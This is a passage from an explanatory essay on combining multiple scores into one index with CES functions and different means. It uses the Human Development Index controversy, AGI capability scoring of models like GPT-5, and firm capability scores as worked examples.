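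In a ranking, that would multiply ρ by a known number. In the estimation it causes a bigger problem, because skill and investment enter the same CES function and must share one exponent. If we raise skill to the twelfth power and leave investment unchanged, no single exponent fits both. The shared exponent also means that the data contain information about the relative scales of skill and investment, so researchers who fix both scales in advance impose one condition too many and bias their estimates. According to Freyberger, a change of units can then alter how long skills seem to last, how much parental investment seems to help, and which investment plan looks best.

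Freyberger shows that many conclusions about ranks, such as how far a given investment plan would move a child who starts in the lowest 10%, do not depend on the units. Ranks have limits, however. If every child's score rises, the data alone may not show whether the children have learned more or the tests have become easier.

### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, is the most widely used index to have changed its elasticity. It combines scores for life expectancy, education and income. Until 2010 it was their plain average, so more income could fully make up for shorter lives. UNDP then switched to the geometric mean.

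UNDP chose the geometric mean so that a poor result in any dimension would show in the total. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) argues more generally that such a choice is justified when strength elsewhere should not erase a deficit in something essential. The geometric mean also made comparisons between countries independent of the upper limits of the three scales. If UNDP raises the life expectancy that earns a full score, every country's index falls by the same percentage.

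The lower limits still matter, and they were behind much of the controversy that followed. Martin Ravallion, an economist at the World Bank, calculated how much extra income per person would make up for one year less of life expectancy in the new index. With income y, life expectancy L and a lowest possible income of y_min, the amount is

y × ln(y/y_min) / (L − 20)

because the index starts counting life expectancy at 20 years and uses the logarithm of income. In 2010 the lowest income on the scale was $163 a year. Zimbabwe had an income of $176 per person and a life expectancy of 47 years, while Qatar had about $79,400 and 76 years.

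| | Income score | Value of a year, plain average | Value of a year, geometric mean | Geometric mean if the scale starts at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | 0.01 | $18 | $0.50 | $3.70 |
| Qatar | 0.95 | $8,200 | $8,800 | $9,500 |

Under the plain average, a year of life is worth about a tenth of annual income in both Qatar and Zimbabwe. The geometric mean barely changes Qatar's figure but lowers Zimbabwe's to 50 cents. Ravallion objected that a poor country whose health system was collapsing could still improve its index with a little economic growth. In Zimbabwe, growth of 0.3% would have made up for a lost year of life.

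As designed, the formula made a small rise in Zimbabwe's income very valuable compared with anything else, because income was by far the country's lowest score. But that score was so close to zero mainly because UNDP had started the scale at the lowest income any country had recorded, which was Zimbabwe's own in 2008. Later editions start the scale at $100. That change alone makes a year of life in Zimbabwe seven times as valuable, though still only a fifth as valuable as under the plain average.

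Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the new index, replied that it measures what people are able to do and be, not their welfare, so its trade-offs are not prices of life. A dollar also does much more for people who have almost nothing. The reply is fair to the intention behind the index, but it does not resolve Ravallion's practical complaint that a government following the index would be rewarded for giving up a year of life for 50 cents. Ravallion recommended a formula that raises each score to a power and then adds the results, rather than a return to perfect substitution, and he asked UNDP to state the trade-offs openly.

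### Scoring general AI

Researchers who want a single number for progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) face the same choices. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each weighted 10%. The average score is 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025. (An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%.) GPT-5 scores 100% on mathematics and on reading and writing, but 0% on storing new information in long-term memory.

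Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no such memory should not be more than halfway to AGI. Fourati calculates the CES aggregate of the ten scores for every ρ from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-5 gets 58% under the arithmetic mean, 16% under the geometric mean and about zero under the harmonic mean. Its average over the range is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

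The geometric mean would be zero without a floor, because one score is zero. Fourati replaces that score with a floor of one millionth of full marks. The table shows how other floors would change GPT-5's result.

| Floor, as a share of full marks | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average over ρ from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 16% | 0% | 24% |
| 1% | 39% | 9% | 36% |
| 5% | 46% | 27% | 45% |
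| 10% | 50% | 38% | 49% |

With ten equally weighted abilities, every tenfold cut in the floor lowers the geometric mean by another 21%. If the floor were a millionth of a percentage point, as Fourati's main formula implies, the result would be 10% instead of 16%. The plain average changes by at most one percentage point across the table.

Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. No test of memory can detect one success in a million attempts. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20 tasks in a 20-task test, so a score of zero on that test is compatible with a floor of 5%. The headline figure of 24% therefore depends as much on the floor as on GPT-5's performance.

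A tiny floor also exaggerates later progress. Fourati imagines a successor that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its geometric mean would be 55%, which is 39 points higher than GPT-5's with Fourati's floor and 16 points higher with a floor of 1%. The plain average would rise by only 3 points.

The range of ρ is also a choice. Half of the range treats the abilities as gross substitutes, and no value in it is as strict as the ρ = 5 in Barr's index. If Hendrycks and colleagues had reported the squares of their scores, the same range would have been equivalent to ρ from −2 to 2 on the scores they did report.

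The ten scores are averages of narrower ones. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning, for example, includes a zero for adapting to rules that change without notice. Fourati calculates that combining the narrower reasoning scores with a weighted geometric mean would lower the 70% to 19%. The total thus depends on which levels of scores are combined with an ordinary average and which with a mean that penalizes weak scores more.

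Fourati supports the lower figure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the makers of a test can produce almost any percentage by choosing harder or easier puzzles.

### Hard tests look like weak abilities

Fourati's second example, which uses 17 published benchmarks from late 2025, shows the difficulty problem. The table gives the plain average and the harmonic mean, calculated from the scores Fourati lists.

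| Model | Plain average | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9% | 61.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2% | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 16.8% | 1.6% |

GPT-5.1 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the plain average and behind it under the harmonic mean. All three models score lowest on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems. That benchmark has a bottleneck share of 63% for GPT-5.1, but the model scores 94% on another mathematics contest, so its low Apex score reflects harder problems rather than a weakness in mathematics. GPT-5.1's second-lowest score, 3.5% on finding things on a computer screen, is a better candidate for a real bottleneck, because Gemini 3 Pro scores 72.7% on the same test.

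### What about current models?

The scores for GPT-5 are more than a year old, and nobody seems to have replaced them. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its ability scores from their paper. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better when run in agent software, especially on memory, but gives no figure. GPT-5's only zero was on memory, so the geometric mean could have risen enormously or hardly at all.

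*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) collects newer benchmark results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on a test of office automation. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, it scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves.

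For the seven benchmarks with published percentages, the plain average is 64% with the lower ARC result and 69% with the higher one. The corresponding harmonic means are 60% and 64%. No score is near zero any more, so the choice of test software changes the result about as much as the choice between the two averages. Neither average measures progress toward AGI, because the seven tests leave out several of the ten abilities. AGI Society notes that no generally accepted test exists.

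In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on the same tasks. They would report the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each of ten faculties, without combining these into a total. Checking whether a system is above the median person on all ten amounts to using the minimum, which needs no elasticity, and the human sample supplies the common scale. Choosing tasks that isolate each faculty still takes judgement, and Burnell and colleagues ask for the uncertainty around every score.

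### Building a score that others can check

The analyst has to choose the scale of the scores before the elasticity. A firm with the same score on every capability gets that score as its result at any ρ. So if b is meant to be the fraction of potential value that a firm realises, firms that score 0.5 on everything must realise half of theirs, and an analyst can check this by finding such firms. If they realise only a quarter, the scores need squaring before the analyst chooses an elasticity. If the purpose is only to rank firms, the analyst can use any scale but has to publish it together with ρ.

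A score of zero needs an explanation. If it means that a test found nothing, the floor should reflect the length of the test. If it means that a law forbids the activity, a separate yes-or-no condition is clearer than a very small number. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI models, sets the floor at one in a billion. An organisation with full marks on two of the three measures and zero on the third therefore gets a geometric mean of 0.001. With a floor of one in a million, it would get 0.01.

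Because ρ is so uncertain, it helps to report the value at which a decision changes. The manufacturer ranks above the firm with 0.5 on everything as long as ρ is below about 1.5, which means an elasticity above 0.4. An investor choosing between them only needs to know whether σ is above or below 0.4. If no plausible value changes the order, ρ doesn't need to be estimated more precisely. *The Token Efficiency Index* uses a simpler version of this check, comparing the arithmetic and geometric means. If an organisation ranks very differently under the two, its good average depends on strengths that offset a real weakness.

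The individual scores should appear next to the total. A total of 0.5 could describe a firm with similar scores on every capability or one with a single severe weakness, and the two need different help. The individual scores also let readers apply their own weights and see whether a low figure comes from a weak capability, a hard test or a missing document.

Dimensions that can replace one another belong in their own group. In an example from Prunty and colleagues, someone with a poor memory for future tasks gets by with careful planning. By contrast, excellent spatial reasoning does not help a driver who cannot remember how to operate the car. Suppose the manufacturer could forecast from its own records, which score 0.3, or from sales data that retailers share, which score 0.8. Software and skill still score 0.9.

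| Treatment of the two data sources | Overall score at ρ = 5 |
|---|---|
| Four separate dimensions | 0.39 |
| Average of the two sources, then CES with software and skill | 0.66 |
| Better of the two sources, then CES with software and skill | 0.86 |

The grouping changes the result more than any choice of ρ between 1 and 5 would. It also makes a weakness easy to hide, so analysts should choose the groups before they see the scores, by asking whether the firm could do the work with only one member of each group.

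Even a carefully built score may fail to predict results. *Beyond headcount and human capital* cites a reassessment of the Global Health Security Index, which rates how well countries are prepared for epidemics. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person, and the relationship reversed only later. Results also depended on how governments used their capabilities, which no choice of weights or elasticity can capture.
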